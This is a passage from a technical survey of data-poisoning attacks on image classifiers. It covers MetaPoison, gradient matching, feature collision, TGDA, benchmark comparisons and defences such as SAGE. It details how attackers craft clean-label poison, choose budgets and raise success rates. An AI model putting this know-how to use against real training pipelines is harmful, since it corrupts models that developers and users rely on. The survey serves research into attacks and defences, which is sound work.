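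Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. Each victim model trained for 200 epochs (passes through the training set) in batches of 125 images, or 80,000 steps. Huang and colleagues kept 24 surrogate models at different stages of training, from untrained to 23 epochs, instead of unrolling a full training run. They repeated the following loop 60 times.

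1. Copy each surrogate, train the copy for two steps on data that include the poison, and measure the adversarial loss on the target.
2. Average the loss over the 24 copies and differentiate back through the two steps to get the hypergradient for every altered pixel.
3. Update the poison and bring any image that has changed too much back within the limits.
4. Discard the copies and train each original surrogate for one more epoch on clean data. Restart any surrogate that has reached the end of its schedule from new random weights.

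In practice, each of the two training steps uses one batch, so the look-ahead repeats batch by batch until it covers the whole training set.

The attacker does not know the victim's initial weights or batch order. Poison optimised against a single surrogate network overfits to that surrogate's weights at that moment, and Huang and colleagues found it ineffective against new networks. Success rose with the number of surrogates and levelled off at around 24. Restarting the surrogates from new initial weights mattered less. Over 100 victim training runs, the poison succeeded 60% of the time with restarts and 51% without them.

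### Feature collision and victims trained from scratch

Before 2020, most clean-label attacks on deep networks used feature collision, a heuristic that Shafahi and co-authors introduced in 2018. A network's last layer classifies an image from a list of numbers, its features, that the earlier layers compute. If f(x) now stands for those features and x_b for the original training image, the attacker looks for the x that minimises

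‖f(x) − f(x_t)‖² + β‖x − x_b‖².

The first term measures the distance to the target in feature space, and the second measures the distance to the original in pixels. When the victim trains on an altered dog image labelled "dog", the last layer learns to classify that region of feature space, which also contains the target bird, as "dog". The attack requires the victim to use nearly the same f as the attacker. A victim who trains from scratch learns different features, so the collision usually disappears.

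In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) measured how much an attack's success depends on the experimental setting. Feature collision succeeded in 92% of trials when they reproduced an original set-up, in which the victim fine-tunes a network that the attacker already has. Success fell to 51% when they randomly cropped and flipped the training images, a standard practice called data augmentation. The success rate was 1.33% when victims trained from scratch.

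Huang and colleagues compared MetaPoison with feature collision in both settings. When the victim fine-tuned an existing network, MetaPoison reached 100% success with about 25 altered images out of 50,000. Feature collision needed many more, and worked only if the attacker first blended a faint copy of the target into each altered image.

The experiments on training from scratch used ten target birds, with a separate set of poisoned dogs for each target and six victim networks trained on each set. The budget is the share of the whole training set that was poisoned, so 1% means 500 images. At that budget, MetaPoison succeeded in 40–90% of cases, depending on the network and the pair of classes, and in 72% for birds and dogs on ResNet20, a standard image network. Feature collision did not succeed at any budget. MetaPoison's success rate fell sharply as the budget dropped from 1% to 0.1%, although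 a single poisoned dog was occasionally enough. Accuracy on other images hardly changed until the budget reached 10%.

The attacker also had a fairly free choice of which wrong label the image would receive. In one test, Huang and colleagues altered 1% of the training set in each of the ten classes and tried to make the model give a bird image each of the nine other labels in turn. On average, the model assigned the intended label 40–50% of the time.

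### Other networks and a commercial service

Poison that Huang and colleagues made on ResNet20 succeeded more than 70% of the time on a six-layer network and on VGG13. Poison made on VGG13 did noticeably worse on ResNet20. Changing the victim's learning rate or batch size, or using data augmentation, made the attack somewhat less successful but did not stop it from working.

They also tested Google Cloud AutoML, a service that trained a model on a customer's data without revealing the architecture or the training procedure. They uploaded CIFAR-10 with the ResNet20 poison and had the service train 20 models for ten target birds. The attack succeeded more than 15% of the time at budgets as low as 0.5%. This is a rough estimate, because with 20 models each success adds five percentage points, but it shows that the poison could work without any knowledge of the victim's training.

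### Computing time and later tests

Making 500 poisoned images took about six GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). Huang and colleagues counted 5,760 forward and backward passes per poisoned image, fewer than the 12,000 that Shafahi and co-authors reported for feature collision. That count leaves out training the surrogates. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) included it and arrived at roughly 8,900 epochs, enough to train 44 victims for 200 epochs each. This is the work needed to attack a single target image. They estimated that attacking ImageNet, which has more than a million images, would take over 500 GPU-days.

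Four of the five people who developed MetaPoison also worked with Geiping on *Witches' Brew*, which reported lower success rates for the attack than the original tests. *Witches' Brew* trained its victim models with data augmentation and weight decay, and each figure comes from ten targets with eight victim models per target. MetaPoison succeeded 42.5% of the time on ResNet-18 and 35% on a six-layer network, even though the pixel limits were two to four times as loose as in the original tests. Gradient matching, a successor that needs less computation, reached 90% and 86% on the same networks.

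Feature collision did better than its earlier score of zero suggests. It succeeded only 1.25% of the time on ResNet-18 but 52.5% of the time on the six-layer network, where MetaPoison reached 35%. With standard errors of 11 to 13 points, that difference is too small to show that feature collision is the stronger attack there. Geiping and colleagues had built feature collision into their own framework, which prepares poison for data augmentation and keeps the best of several restarts, so part of the original gap may have come from how well each attack was set up. Setup is a much less likely explanation for the gap on the deeper ResNet-18.

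An average over targets can also hide large differences between them, which Huang and colleagues saw among 20 aeroplane images. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined these differences for newer attacks, though not for MetaPoison. They ran gradient matching on 100 aeroplane images with each of the nine wrong labels, training eight victim models for each combination. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the combinations succeeded every time and 17% succeeded less than 40% of the time. Images that clean models classified correctly throughout training were generally harder to poison. MetaPoison's scores from 2020 come from ten targets per pair of classes, so a different ten could have changed them considerably.

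### Why two steps can be enough for one image

The two-step adversarial loss poorly predicted the final result. In a test with frogs as poison and an aeroplane as target, the average loss over the surrogates fell from about 9 to about 4 in the first 25 rounds of the loop and then stayed flat. It never went below zero, so on average the surrogates did not misclassify the target after two steps of training on the poison, but victims trained from scratch on the same poison did.

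Small changes can also add up this way in the straight-line example. If the poisoning point is at (3, −1) and training starts from the clean slope of 1 with a step size of 0.01, two steps lower the slope to 0.78, while full training lowers it to 0.143. An attacker who wants a prediction below 0.5 at the validation point would think the attack had failed after two steps, although it succeeds with full training.

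For a single target, the attacker mainly needs each step on the poison to move the target's score in the right direction. If that direction stays roughly the same throughout training, thousands of small changes will move the target across the decision boundary, even if the two-step estimate of their size is wrong. Training curves for one target bird fit this explanation. Across 72 victim models at each poison budget, the adversarial loss started at about the same level. It then rose to around 12 without poison, stayed near zero at a budget of 0.5%, and fell to about −6 at 5%.

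Looking more than two steps ahead brought little benefit. One step gave clearly weaker poison than two, but success was about the same from two to nine steps and slightly higher at twelve. Huang and colleagues justify the short look-ahead partly with the proof about truncated unrolling in *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization*. That proof covers the last steps of a run that ends near a minimum, but most of the surrogates are still far from the end of training, so the ablation is better evidence for this choice.

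The search still missed better attacks. The poison kept improving when Huang and colleagues extended the loop from 60 rounds to 200. They also optimised 5,000 poisoned dog images together, kept 500 of them, and compared these with 500 optimised directly from the same original photographs. The subset did more damage, although a perfect direct search could have found it. Six direct searches from different random seeds gave almost identical results, so agreement between restarts does not show that the search has found the best attack.

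### Short-horizon bias

Looking ahead two training steps is less suited to damage that depends on where training ends. Suppose a change to the poison moves the model in two directions, one where the training loss curves steeply (curvature 1) and one where it is nearly flat (curvature 0.01). After full training, the first shift adds 1 to the attacker's objective and the second subtracts 5, so the change works against the attacker. With a step size of 0.5, two training steps complete 75% of the first shift but only about 1% of the second. The attacker therefore estimates the effect as 0.75 − 0.05 = +0.70, when the true effect is −4.

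*On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a general property of short unrolling, which mostly captures the steep directions. Wu and colleagues had earlier found a related effect in learning rates. On an artificial problem with 1,000 parameters and noisy gradients, they compared a schedule that minimised the loss one step ahead with one optimised for all 250 steps. The one-step schedule cut the learning rate early, which quickly reduced the loss in the steep directions but made little progress in the flat ones. Its final loss was 63.9, compared with 4.25 for the 250-step schedule. The gap appeared only when the gradients were noisy and the curvature uneven, as is usual in neural networks.

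A longer horizon does not always help. *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (2021) compared short horizons with differentiation through whole training runs of 200 to 1,000 steps. The full horizon gave much better results on small regression datasets but made little difference on Fashion-MNIST. The study tentatively suggests that the search on Fashion-MNIST gets stuck in local optima of similar quality whichever gradient it follows.

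MetaPoison's results on general damage are consistent with short-horizon bias. When Huang and colleagues changed the goal to lowering accuracy on all images, the error rose by only a few percentage points. They suggest that targeting so many images places too many constraints on the poison, and the tight limits on changes to each image would also have limited the damage. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) differentiated through the whole of training and cut CIFAR-10 accuracy by 14 points by poisoning 2.5% of the data. That attack could change labels as well as images, so the horizon may explain only part of the difference.

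### Warm starts

An attacker can also save time by using a warm start, which continues training from the previous trained weights after each change to the poison. A cold start trains again from the initial weights. Vicol and colleagues prove that the two are equivalent if the inner problem has a single, well-defined minimum and each round of training reaches it. This is consistent with Grazzi and co-authors' experiments with linear models, where the choice made little difference.

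When a problem has many solutions, the weights can retain information from earlier versions of the data. Vicol and colleagues showed this with dataset distillation, which compresses a training set into a few artificial examples, adjusted so that a model trained on them does well on the original data. With a single artificial image, accuracy on the original data was as follows:

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
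|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start | 30.7% | 33.2% | 17.6% |
| Warm start, keeping the model from the search | 90.8% | 88.2% | 50.3% |
| Warm start, then a new model trained on the final image | 12.9% | 7.0% | 10.2% |

The warm-started model had learned from every version of the image. A new model trained on only the last version and did about as well as guessing among ten classes. A poisoning attack could fail in the same way, appearing to work on the attacker's own model but having no effect on the victim's, because the victim trains only on the final poison.

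MetaPoison avoids this problem even though its surrogates keep their weights from one round to the next. It discards the copies that train on the poison and trains the surrogates themselves only on clean data, so earlier poison never affects their weights. This design adds to the short-horizon bias, because every look-ahead starts from one of 24 surrogates that have never trained on poison, whereas a victim halfway through training has already trained on it for 100 epochs.

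## Gradient matching in place of the inner problem

MetaPoison simulated only two training steps ahead, but it still needed 24 surrogates and many passes over the whole training set. Gradient matching, an attack by Geiping and colleagues, removes this simulation. It trains one surrogate on clean data and keeps it fixed during the search for poison.

An attacker who could add anything to the training set would add the target image with the wrong label, so that every training step on it would push the model towards the wrong answer. A clean-label attacker cannot do this, but can alter permitted images so that training on them pushes the parameters in nearly the same direction.

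### The cosine objective

Let w be the frozen surrogate's parameters. The gradient that the mislabelled target would produce is g_adv = ∇_w L_adv(w). The altered images, with their own correct labels, produce training gradients that add up to g_p. The attacker minimises

B = 1 − (g_adv · g_p) / (‖g_adv‖ ‖g_p‖).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Because the surrogate is frozen, g_adv never changes. Each step of the search differentiates g_p with respect to the pixels, which involves only the poisoned images.

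Apart from the scaling by length, the search direction is (∇ₓ∇_w ℒ) g_adv, which is the implicit differentiation formula without the inverse Hessian. The inverse Hessian gives extra weight to flat directions of the training loss, along which long training eventually moves the parameters a long way. Gradient matching weights all directions equally, so it has a short-horizon bias similar to MetaPoison's.

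A model with two weights shows how the objective works. It predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and training minimises half the squared error, so an example's gradient is its error (prediction minus label) times its input. The surrogate's weights are (1, 1). It predicts 3 for the target (1, 2), but the attacker wants 0, so g_adv = 3 × (1, 2) = (3, 6). The attacker may change each input of the training example (2, 1), whose label is 3, by up to 0.5. The surrogate fits the unaltered example exactly, so its gradient is zero. Two possible alterations are:

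| Altered input | Error | g_p | Cosine | g_adv · g_p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2.5, 1.5) | 1 | (2.5, 1.5) | 0.844 | 16.5 |
| (1.6, 1.5) | 0.1 | (0.16, 0.15) | 0.938 | 1.38 |

The last column is the rate at which a small training step on the poison lowers the adversarial loss. The cosine does not depend on the length of the gradient, so the second alteration scores better on the cosine objective even though the first lowers the loss about twelve times as fast.

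In large networks this matters less than the example suggests. Gradient lengths vary greatly during training, so a match in length at one stage would not last. On ResNet-18, the cosine objective, which matches only direction, succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 61% for an objective that also matched length. In much narrower versions of the network, matching both worked better.

### When the victim's parameters differ

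The poison's gradient depends on the weights at which the victim computes it. Suppose the victim's weights in the example are (0.5, 1). The model then predicts 2.75 for the poison (2.5, 1.5), which is below the label of 3, so the poison's gradient changes sign. The cosine falls from 0.844 to −0.844, and training on the poison raises the target's prediction instead of lowering it.

Geiping and colleagues give conditions under which poison keeps working. Let γ be the angle between g_adv and the gradient of the whole training loss ℒ, and let K limit how fast the gradient of L_adv can change. If the victim trains by plain gradient descent with a step size α that satisfies

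αK < β cos γ × ‖∇L_adv‖ / ‖∇ℒ‖, for some fixed β below 1,

then the step lowers the adversarial loss. (The appendix has the ratio this way round, while the main text inverts it.) They add that if L_adv has a lower bound and cos γ eventually stays above a fixed positive number, the gradient of L_adv shrinks to zero, so training ends at a stationary point of the attacker's objective.

The first conclusion is sound, but the second needs a further assumption. If a victim in the example starts at (1, 1) and trains only on the poison (2.5, 1.5) with a step size of 0.05, every step satisfies the condition and the cosine stays at 0.844. But training stops near (0.71, 0.82), because the model fits the poison exactly there. The prediction for the target has fallen only from 3 to 2.35, and the gradient of L_adv is still far from zero. The proof does not rule out the training gradient vanishing first.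 Even a stationary point of L_adv may not give the target the wrong label.

The conditions concern the whole training gradient at every stage of training, but the attack aligns only the poison's share of it, at one set of weights. At a budget of 1%, the other 99% of the images are clean. Even so, measurements from a ResNet-18 trained on poisoned data are encouraging for the attacker. The average cosine between g_adv and the training gradient stayed positive throughout, whereas in a clean model it turned negative after the early epochs.

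He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, tried to make the poison less dependent on the surrogate's exact weights. They move the weights a short way in the direction that raises the adversarial loss most and compute g_adv there, so the poison has to work on a nearby model that is harder to attack. They report that this strengthened several kinds of attack, including attacks on victim models with a different architecture from the surrogate.

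### Results and computing time

In their main CIFAR-10 tests, Geiping and colleagues poisoned 1% of the whole training set, or 500 images, changing each pixel value by up to 16 on the 0–255 scale. The attack succeeded 90% of the time on ResNet-18, about twice MetaPoison's rate, and lowered accuracy on other images by only about 0.1 percentage points.

Each search ran for 250 steps from each of eight random starts, making 2,000 passes over 500 images. This processes as many images as 20 epochs on the full training set, while MetaPoison needed the equivalent of about 8,900 epochs. The comparison is rough because differentiating a gradient takes longer than an ordinary pass, and gradient matching also needs a trained surrogate.

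This reduction in computation made ImageNet a practical target. With a publicly available network as the surrogate, making the poison took less than four GPU-hours. MetaPoison would have needed an estimated 500 GPU-days or more, about 3,000 times as long. At a budget of 0.05% and a pixel limit of 8, the attack succeeded on ResNet-18 in 80% of cases. Such ImageNet success rates come from ten targets with one victim model each, so 80% means eight successes.

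The attack could work even when the victim trained on only part of the data. It succeeded in all five runs after half of the ImageNet training images, clean and poisoned alike, were randomly removed, and in three of five after 70% were removed. Google Cloud AutoML was harder to attack. For a single target, with the limit on pixel changes raised to 32, the wrong label was among the top five predictions of all five models but ranked first in only one.

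Precision fell when the attacker tried to cause several misclassifications at once. With a budget of 1%, success per target fell from 90% for one CIFAR-10 image to 65% for two and 36% for four. Raising the budget for four targets to 4%, or 1% per target, raised success only to 65%, and at 6% it fell to 46%. An attacker with the larger budget could have left the extra images unaltered, so a perfect search should not do worse. The standard errors are 5 and 6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

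### Restarts, augmentation and ensembles

Restarts deal with local optima in the search over pixels. The attacker starts from several random alterations and keeps the result with the lowest B. More restarts and longer searches both raised the success rate, which fell from 91% to 40% when the search stopped after 50 steps instead of 250. But the attacker ranks the results by their alignment on the surrogate, so restarts cannot correct for differences between the surrogate and the victim.

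Data augmentation creates a different problem, because the attacker never sees the exact copies the victim trains on. Poison that always succeeded against victims trained without augmentation succeeded only 32.5% of the time against victims trained with it. Geiping and colleagues therefore applied random crops, shifts and flips to the poison at every step of the search and differentiated through them, which raised the success rate to 91%.

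An ensemble averages the objective over several surrogates, as MetaPoison does. Eight surrogates without augmentation in the search gave 79%. The published table lists the victim models for this result as trained without augmentation, which would mean that eight surrogates did worse than one. The entry may be a mistake, since augmentation is described in the accompanying text as a substitute for the ensemble that needs less computation. For ImageNet, the researchers used restarts and augmentation but no ensemble, because of the computation needed to train extra surrogates.

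### Six attacks under matched conditions

Attacks on image models are hard to compare because each study chose its own networks, classes and limits. Schwarzschild and colleagues first reproduced the original set-ups of four attacks, then tested six attacks under common rules. Every attacker could change each pixel value by at most 8 and had the same random targets and starting images. In the transfer tests, the victim froze a pretrained network that the attacker also had and trained only a new last layer. In the other tests, the victim trained a network from scratch. TinyImageNet has 100,000 small training photographs in 200 classes.

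| Attack | Original set-up | Transfer, CIFAR-10 | From scratch, CIFAR-10 | From scratch, TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 1.3% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 33% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Bullseye polytope | not reproduced | 85% | 2.3% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | not reproduced | not tested | 26% | 32% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 10% | 2.7% | 0% |

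The two polytope attacks are related to feature collision and surround the target with poison in feature space. The bullseye version also places the target near the centre. Bullseye polytope was by far the strongest attack on the frozen CIFAR-10 network but almost useless against CIFAR-10 victims trained from scratch, where only gradient matching worked. On TinyImageNet, bullseye polytope scored 12 points higher than gradient matching even when victims were trained from scratch. This lead is weak evidence because each attack had only 25 trials, with standard errors of nearly 10 points.

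The ranking of feature collision and convex polytope also changed. Convex polytope did slightly better in the CIFAR-10 transfer test, which allowed 25 poisoned images. With 250 images, feature collision succeeded 93% of the time and convex polytope 49%.

Single changes to the original set-ups were often enough to ruin an attack:

- Feature collision fell from 92% to 4% when the victim used ResNet-18 instead of a small older network, and to 7% when the victim saw a mirror image of the target.
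- The clean-label backdoor fell from 86% to 10% when the pixel limit dropped from 16 to 8.
- Convex polytope rose from 88% to 100% when the pretrained network came from a different dataset.

With the poisoning budget held at 1%, increasing the training set from 500 to 50,000 images lowered the success rate of convex polytope from 100% to 26% and raised that of the clean-label backdoor from 6% to 92%. Comparing studies by percentage budget alone can therefore mislead when their training sets differ in size.

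Schwarzschild and colleagues did not run these one-change tests on gradient matching, but its benchmark score also depended on the victim's architecture. Poison made on ResNet-18 succeeded 45% of the time on that architecture, 25% on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG11. Geiping and colleagues also ran the benchmark with ensembles of surrogates. Using four ResNet-18 surrogates did not help on VGG11, where success was 7%, but using six surrogates, two of each architecture, raised it to 35%.

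The 45% rate on ResNet-18 is half that in the original tests. The tighter pixel limit probably explains part of the drop, and the benchmark's victim models also trained for 200 epochs instead of 40. The benchmark's public leaderboard, run by Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, lists only the original six attacks.

### Easy and hard targets

Xu and colleagues showed how much success varies between targets and also looked for a way to predict it. They ranked CIFAR-10 images by how often clean models classified them correctly over the course of training, then ran gradient matching on the 50 highest-ranked and 50 lowest-ranked images in each class. They used nine wrong labels and eight victim models for each image, for a total of 72,000 runs. Among aeroplanes, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on the consistently classified images and 94% on the others. The gap was wider on VGG-13, where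 success rates under two different wrong labels were 9% and 22% for the consistently classified images and 100% under both labels for the others.

Increasing the poison budget beyond 1% helped only a little on hard targets. On ten of them, the success rate was 64% at a budget of 1%, 78% at 2% and 73% at 5%. On ten easy targets, it was already 70% at 0.1%. The plateau on hard targets could come from the pixel limit, which constrains any poison, or from matching gradients on only one surrogate, and these tests do not distinguish between the two.

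The ranking also failed on TinyImageNet, where gradient matching succeeded more often on images ranked as hard than on those ranked as easy. Xu and colleagues suspect that models trained on only 500 images per class behave too erratically during training for the ranking to be reliable.

### Defences for image models

Unlike feature-collision poison, poison made by gradient matching does not stand out in feature space. When Geiping and colleagues poisoned 2,000 of the 5,000 images in a CIFAR-10 class, a filter that removed the 500 most unusual images caught 248 poisoned ones, compared with 200 for random removal. Adding noise to the training gradients, as in differentially private training, limited the influence of each image, but adding enough to bring attack success below 15% reduced the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

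A defender who has already found some of the poison can do much better. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, assume that an expert has confirmed two CIFAR-10 images as poisoned and 20 as clean. A separate network, trained on other images, measures how similar each remaining training image is to these 22. The defence removes an image if its weighted similarity to the poisoned examples is at least as high as to the clean ones. Against gradient matching, it removed on average between 480 and 496 of the 500 poisoned images, along with about 330 to 420 clean ones.

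| Pixel limit | No defence | SAGE | Deep k-NN | Meta-Sift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 75% | 0–5% | 10% | 20% |
| 16 | 95% | 5% | 10% | 40% |
| 22 | 100% | 0–5% | 5% | 60% |

These attack success rates come from 20 poisoned datasets per row. The 75% without a defence is 30 points above the benchmark's 45% at the same pixel limit, and sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

The other defences gave puzzling results. Deep k-NN, which removes images whose labels disagree with those of similar images, found only 19 of the 500 poisoned images at a pixel limit of 8, yet the attack's success rate fell from 75% to 10%. It discarded about 0.4% of the training set, but accuracy fell by five points. Some other difference between the defended and undefended training runs may explain part of both drops. The number of poisoned images SAGE found is therefore better evidence that it works than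 the fall in attack success. Han and colleagues also point out that an attacker who knew about SAGE could make the poison less similar to the confirmed examples.

Other defences keep every image but try to erase the alterations. *PUREVQ-GAN* (2025) rebuilds each training image from 512 learned patterns, which discards fine detail. With this defence, gradient matching never succeeded on CIFAR-10, and accuracy stayed above 91%. JPEG compression kept the attack's success rate below 2% in the same tests. Augmentation also seemed to stop most of the poison until attackers included it in their search. These results may therefore not hold against an attacker who differentiates through an approximation of the defence.

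A developer may discover the attack only after training. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) describes a statistical test that detected gradient matching on CIFAR-10 in an experiment with 100 pairs of clean and poisoned models. Removing the effect from a trained model is harder. Machine unlearning tries to cancel the influence of chosen training examples without retraining from scratch. According to *Position* (2026), Pawelczyk and co-authors found that existing methods often fail to remove the effects of poison even when all the chosen examples are poisoned. *Delta-Influence* (2024) cites gradient matching as one of the attacks that proved difficult to undo in that study.

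## Total gradient descent ascent on neural networks

MetaPoison and gradient matching each target a chosen image. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, returned to the older goal of lowering a network's accuracy on all test images. Earlier attacks of this kind had mostly been tested on small training sets. When Lu et al. reran the 2012 and 2017 attacks at a fixed budget of 3%, both became weaker as the training set grew. They therefore used all of MNIST and CIFAR-10, setting aside 30% of the training images for validation. A 3% budget then allows 1,260 poisoning points on MNIST and 1,050 on CIFAR-10.

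### The leader and follower game

Lu and colleagues treat poisoning as a Stackelberg game, with the attacker as leader and the developer as follower. This is the usual bilevel problem, but framing it as a game makes it easier to see what changes when the developer moves first or when both players share a loss.

If the attacker and the learner share a loss, the game is zero-sum: the attacker raises the loss on the whole training set, poison included, while training lowers it. That loss depends directly on the poison, so the attacker needs no hypergradient. However, the attacker can also raise the loss by making the poison hard to fit, without harming predictions on clean data, as with the Nopt attack on linear regression. On MNIST, the zero-sum version lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by only 0.02 points and slightly raised the accuracy of two neural networks.

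The main attack therefore keeps the two losses separate, with the attacker maximising the loss on clean validation data. The simplest algorithm for such a game is gradient descent ascent, in which each player steps along the gradient of their own loss while treating the other's choice as fixed. It fails here because the attacker's gradient is zero when the model's parameters are fixed.

### The total gradient

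Total gradient descent ascent (TGDA) gives the attacker a gradient that includes the follower's response. It is the implicit differentiation formula from the 2012 attack, computed at the model's current parameters w_t instead of at the end of training:

D = −(∇ₓ∇_w ℒ)(∇²_w ℒ)⁻¹ ∇_w L, at w = w_t.

In each round, the attacker takes one step along D, and the model then takes 20 ordinary training steps. The model keeps its parameters between rounds, so no attacker step requires a full training run. The conjugate gradient method computes the product with the inverse Hessian.

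The straight-line example shows how soon the correction becomes useful. Suppose the poisoning point is (1, −1), the model starts at the clean slope of 1, and the training step size is 0.1.

| Training steps on the poison | Slope w | Total gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.087 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.114 |
| 3 | 0.688 | 0.124 |
| Fully trained | 0.667 | 0.130 |

The first value is zero because the clean model fits the validation point perfectly. After one step on the poison, the total gradient has the right sign and two-thirds of the right size. Early estimates can be less accurate, and at a slope of 1.1 even the sign is wrong.

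The total gradient is even less accurate for a neural network. Liao and colleagues point out that conjugate gradients need a Hessian without negative curvature, but a network's Hessian often has some.

### A network that makes the poison

The back-gradient attack optimises one poisoning point at a time, so 1,260 points require 1,260 searches. Lu and colleagues instead train a second neural network, the attacker network, to turn ordinary training images into poison. It takes an image and its label and produces an altered image with the same label. The attacker optimises the network's weights θ, using the chain rule to carry the total gradient from the pixels back to θ. Each update to θ changes every poisoned image. The running time does not grow with the budget, and the trained network can produce tens of thousands of poisoning points in one pass.

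The disadvantage is that all the poison must come from a single function. A perfect search over individual pixels would do at least as well, because it could choose any image the attacker network can make. Lu and co-authors suspect that their attacker network was not flexible enough to produce very strong poison against neural networks. Its images looked almost unchanged when the target was a neural network, but were visibly different when the target was logistic regression. Lu and co-authors class the attack as clean-label, although nothing in it explicitly limits how far a pixel may change.

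Before the attack, they train the attacker network to reproduce its input and train the classifier on clean data. After 200 epochs of the attack, they train a new classifier from scratch on the clean data and the poison, and measure its accuracy. The attacker knows the training data, the victim's architecture and the training procedure, but not the test data.

### Damage and running time

The MNIST models were a logistic regression, a small three-layer network, and a convolutional network. The comparison included label flips, the back-gradient attack, and two versions of a min-max attack. The original version uses the zero-sum objective, and the improved version also requires the poison to have a low loss on a chosen bad model. The table gives the fall in test accuracy, in percentage points, at a budget of 3%, and each attack's running time in hours.

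| Attack | Logistic regression | Small network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flips | 1.52 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Min-max | 2.55 (0.7 h) | −0.03 (13 h) | −0.42 (63 h) |
| Improved min-max | 2.79 (19 h) | 0.22 (73 h) | 0.06 (246 h) |
| Back-gradient | 2.53 (27 h) | 0.37 (239 h) | 0.09 (2,153 h) |
| TGDA | 2.79 (1.1 h) | 1.50 (15 h) | 1.11 (75 h) |

The back-gradient attack on the convolutional network took about 90 days of computing and had almost no effect, while TGDA took about three days. The study describes TGDA as at least ten times as fast as earlier attacks, which is true of every comparison with back-gradient but not of those with the min-max attacks. On the networks, the improved min-max attack took only three to five times as long as TGDA. The original min-max attack was slightly faster than TGDA but did not harm the networks.

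On logistic regression, TGDA only matched the improved min-max attack, and label flips did more than half as much damage without any optimisation. The flips relabelled each digit y as 10 − y. Taken literally, this rule leaves every 5 correctly labelled, so the baseline could have been a little stronger.

Lu and colleagues conclude that neural networks are more robust than logistic regression, and convolutional networks more robust still. This ranking holds for the percentage points of accuracy lost, but it reverses when the loss is measured relative to each model's error rate before the attack. The attack more than doubled the convolutional network's error rate, from 0.87% to 1.98%, and raised that of logistic regression by about a third, from 7.65% to 10.44%.

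On CIFAR-10, they compared TGDA with MetaPoison, adapted to lower accuracy in general.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Label flips | MetaPoison | TGDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 69.44% | 0.45 | 1.13 (35 h) | 4.29 (42 h) |
| ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 0.16 | 2.05 (108 h) | 5.54 (162 h) |

TGDA doubled ResNet-18's error rate. Lu and co-authors attribute MetaPoison's weaker result to its being designed for single targets. Short-horizon bias from its two-step look-ahead could also be a cause.

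Running TGDA on ResNet-18 in its original form required too much computation, so the data was split into eight parts, each attacked on a separate GPU. If the reported 162 hours are elapsed time, the attack used nearly 1,300 GPU-hours. According to the paper, poisoning deeper models such as ResNet, or larger datasets such as ImageNet, still requires a lot of computation.

Adding more poison strengthened the attack only modestly. Even at a budget of 100%, where half of the training set is poison, accuracy fell by far less than the budget. Lu and co-authors had hoped for a fall much larger than the share of poison. They later called these results "underwhelming" in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), which asks whether larger drops are possible at this budget.

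In a separate test, poison made with the zero-sum objective replaced clean training images instead of being added to them. ResNet-18 still reached 85.77% accuracy when 80% of its training images were poison, but only 16.65% when all of them were, which shows how strongly clean examples protect a model.

### Settings that changed the damage

Several of the study's tests show that TGDA stopped short of the best attack, most clearly when poison was transferred between models. Poison optimised against the convolutional network lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 3.22 points, whereas poison optimised against logistic regression itself lowered it by 2.79. Both attacks had the same budget, so optimising directly against logistic regression, whose inner problem is convex, missed a better solution. Poison made for the convolutional network also lowered the small network's accuracy by 1.47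 points, almost as much as poison made for the small network itself. Poison made for logistic regression lowered the networks' accuracy by less than 0.3 points.

The number of steps per round mattered too.

| Attacker steps | Training steps | Logistic regression | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.38 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 20 | 2.79 | 1.50 |
| 20 | 1 | 3.06 | 1.71 |
| 20 | 20 | 2.57 | 1.19 |

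With no training steps, the attacker optimises against the clean model throughout, and the attack fails. The straight-line example suggests that this is partly because a model that already fits the validation data gives the attacker little or no gradient. Taking 20 attacker steps for each training step did the most damage but took ten times as much computation as the default, because the total gradient takes a lot of computation. Taking 20 steps of each did less damage than the default, despite using more computation.

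The attack was also much weaker without pretraining the attacker network. The drops shrank to 0.26 points for logistic regression, 0.57 for the small network and 0.41 for the convolutional network, and the poisoned images looked visibly different from the training images. Lu and colleagues take this as evidence that poison needs to resemble clean data. Convergence to a poor local optimum would explain the results at least as well, because the attacker network has the same architecture with or without pretraining and could in principle reach the same weights.

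Lu and co-authors also reversed the order, so that the defender led and the attacker followed. The drops shrank to 2.56, 1.06 and 0.47 points, and they infer that a model is more robust if its developer acts first. However, their test procedure still trains the victim from scratch on the finished poison. The weaker results may therefore be due more to the search failing to anticipate retraining than to any advantage for the developer.

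Another variant, a cold start, reset the classifier to its clean parameters in each round instead of continuing from the previous round. It also did less damage, with drops of 2.41, 1.27 and 0.80 points. As published, the update always takes one step from the clean parameters, so the classifier stays close to the clean model. This variant is therefore a weak test of what full retraining in every round would achieve.

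Simple filters reduced the damage only slightly. Discarding the 3% of training points with the largest loss left drops of 2.56, 1.49 and 1.10 points. The most effective defence tested, the gradient-based filter SEVER, still left drops of 2.13, 1.32 and 0.98 points.

### A structured approximation of the Hessian

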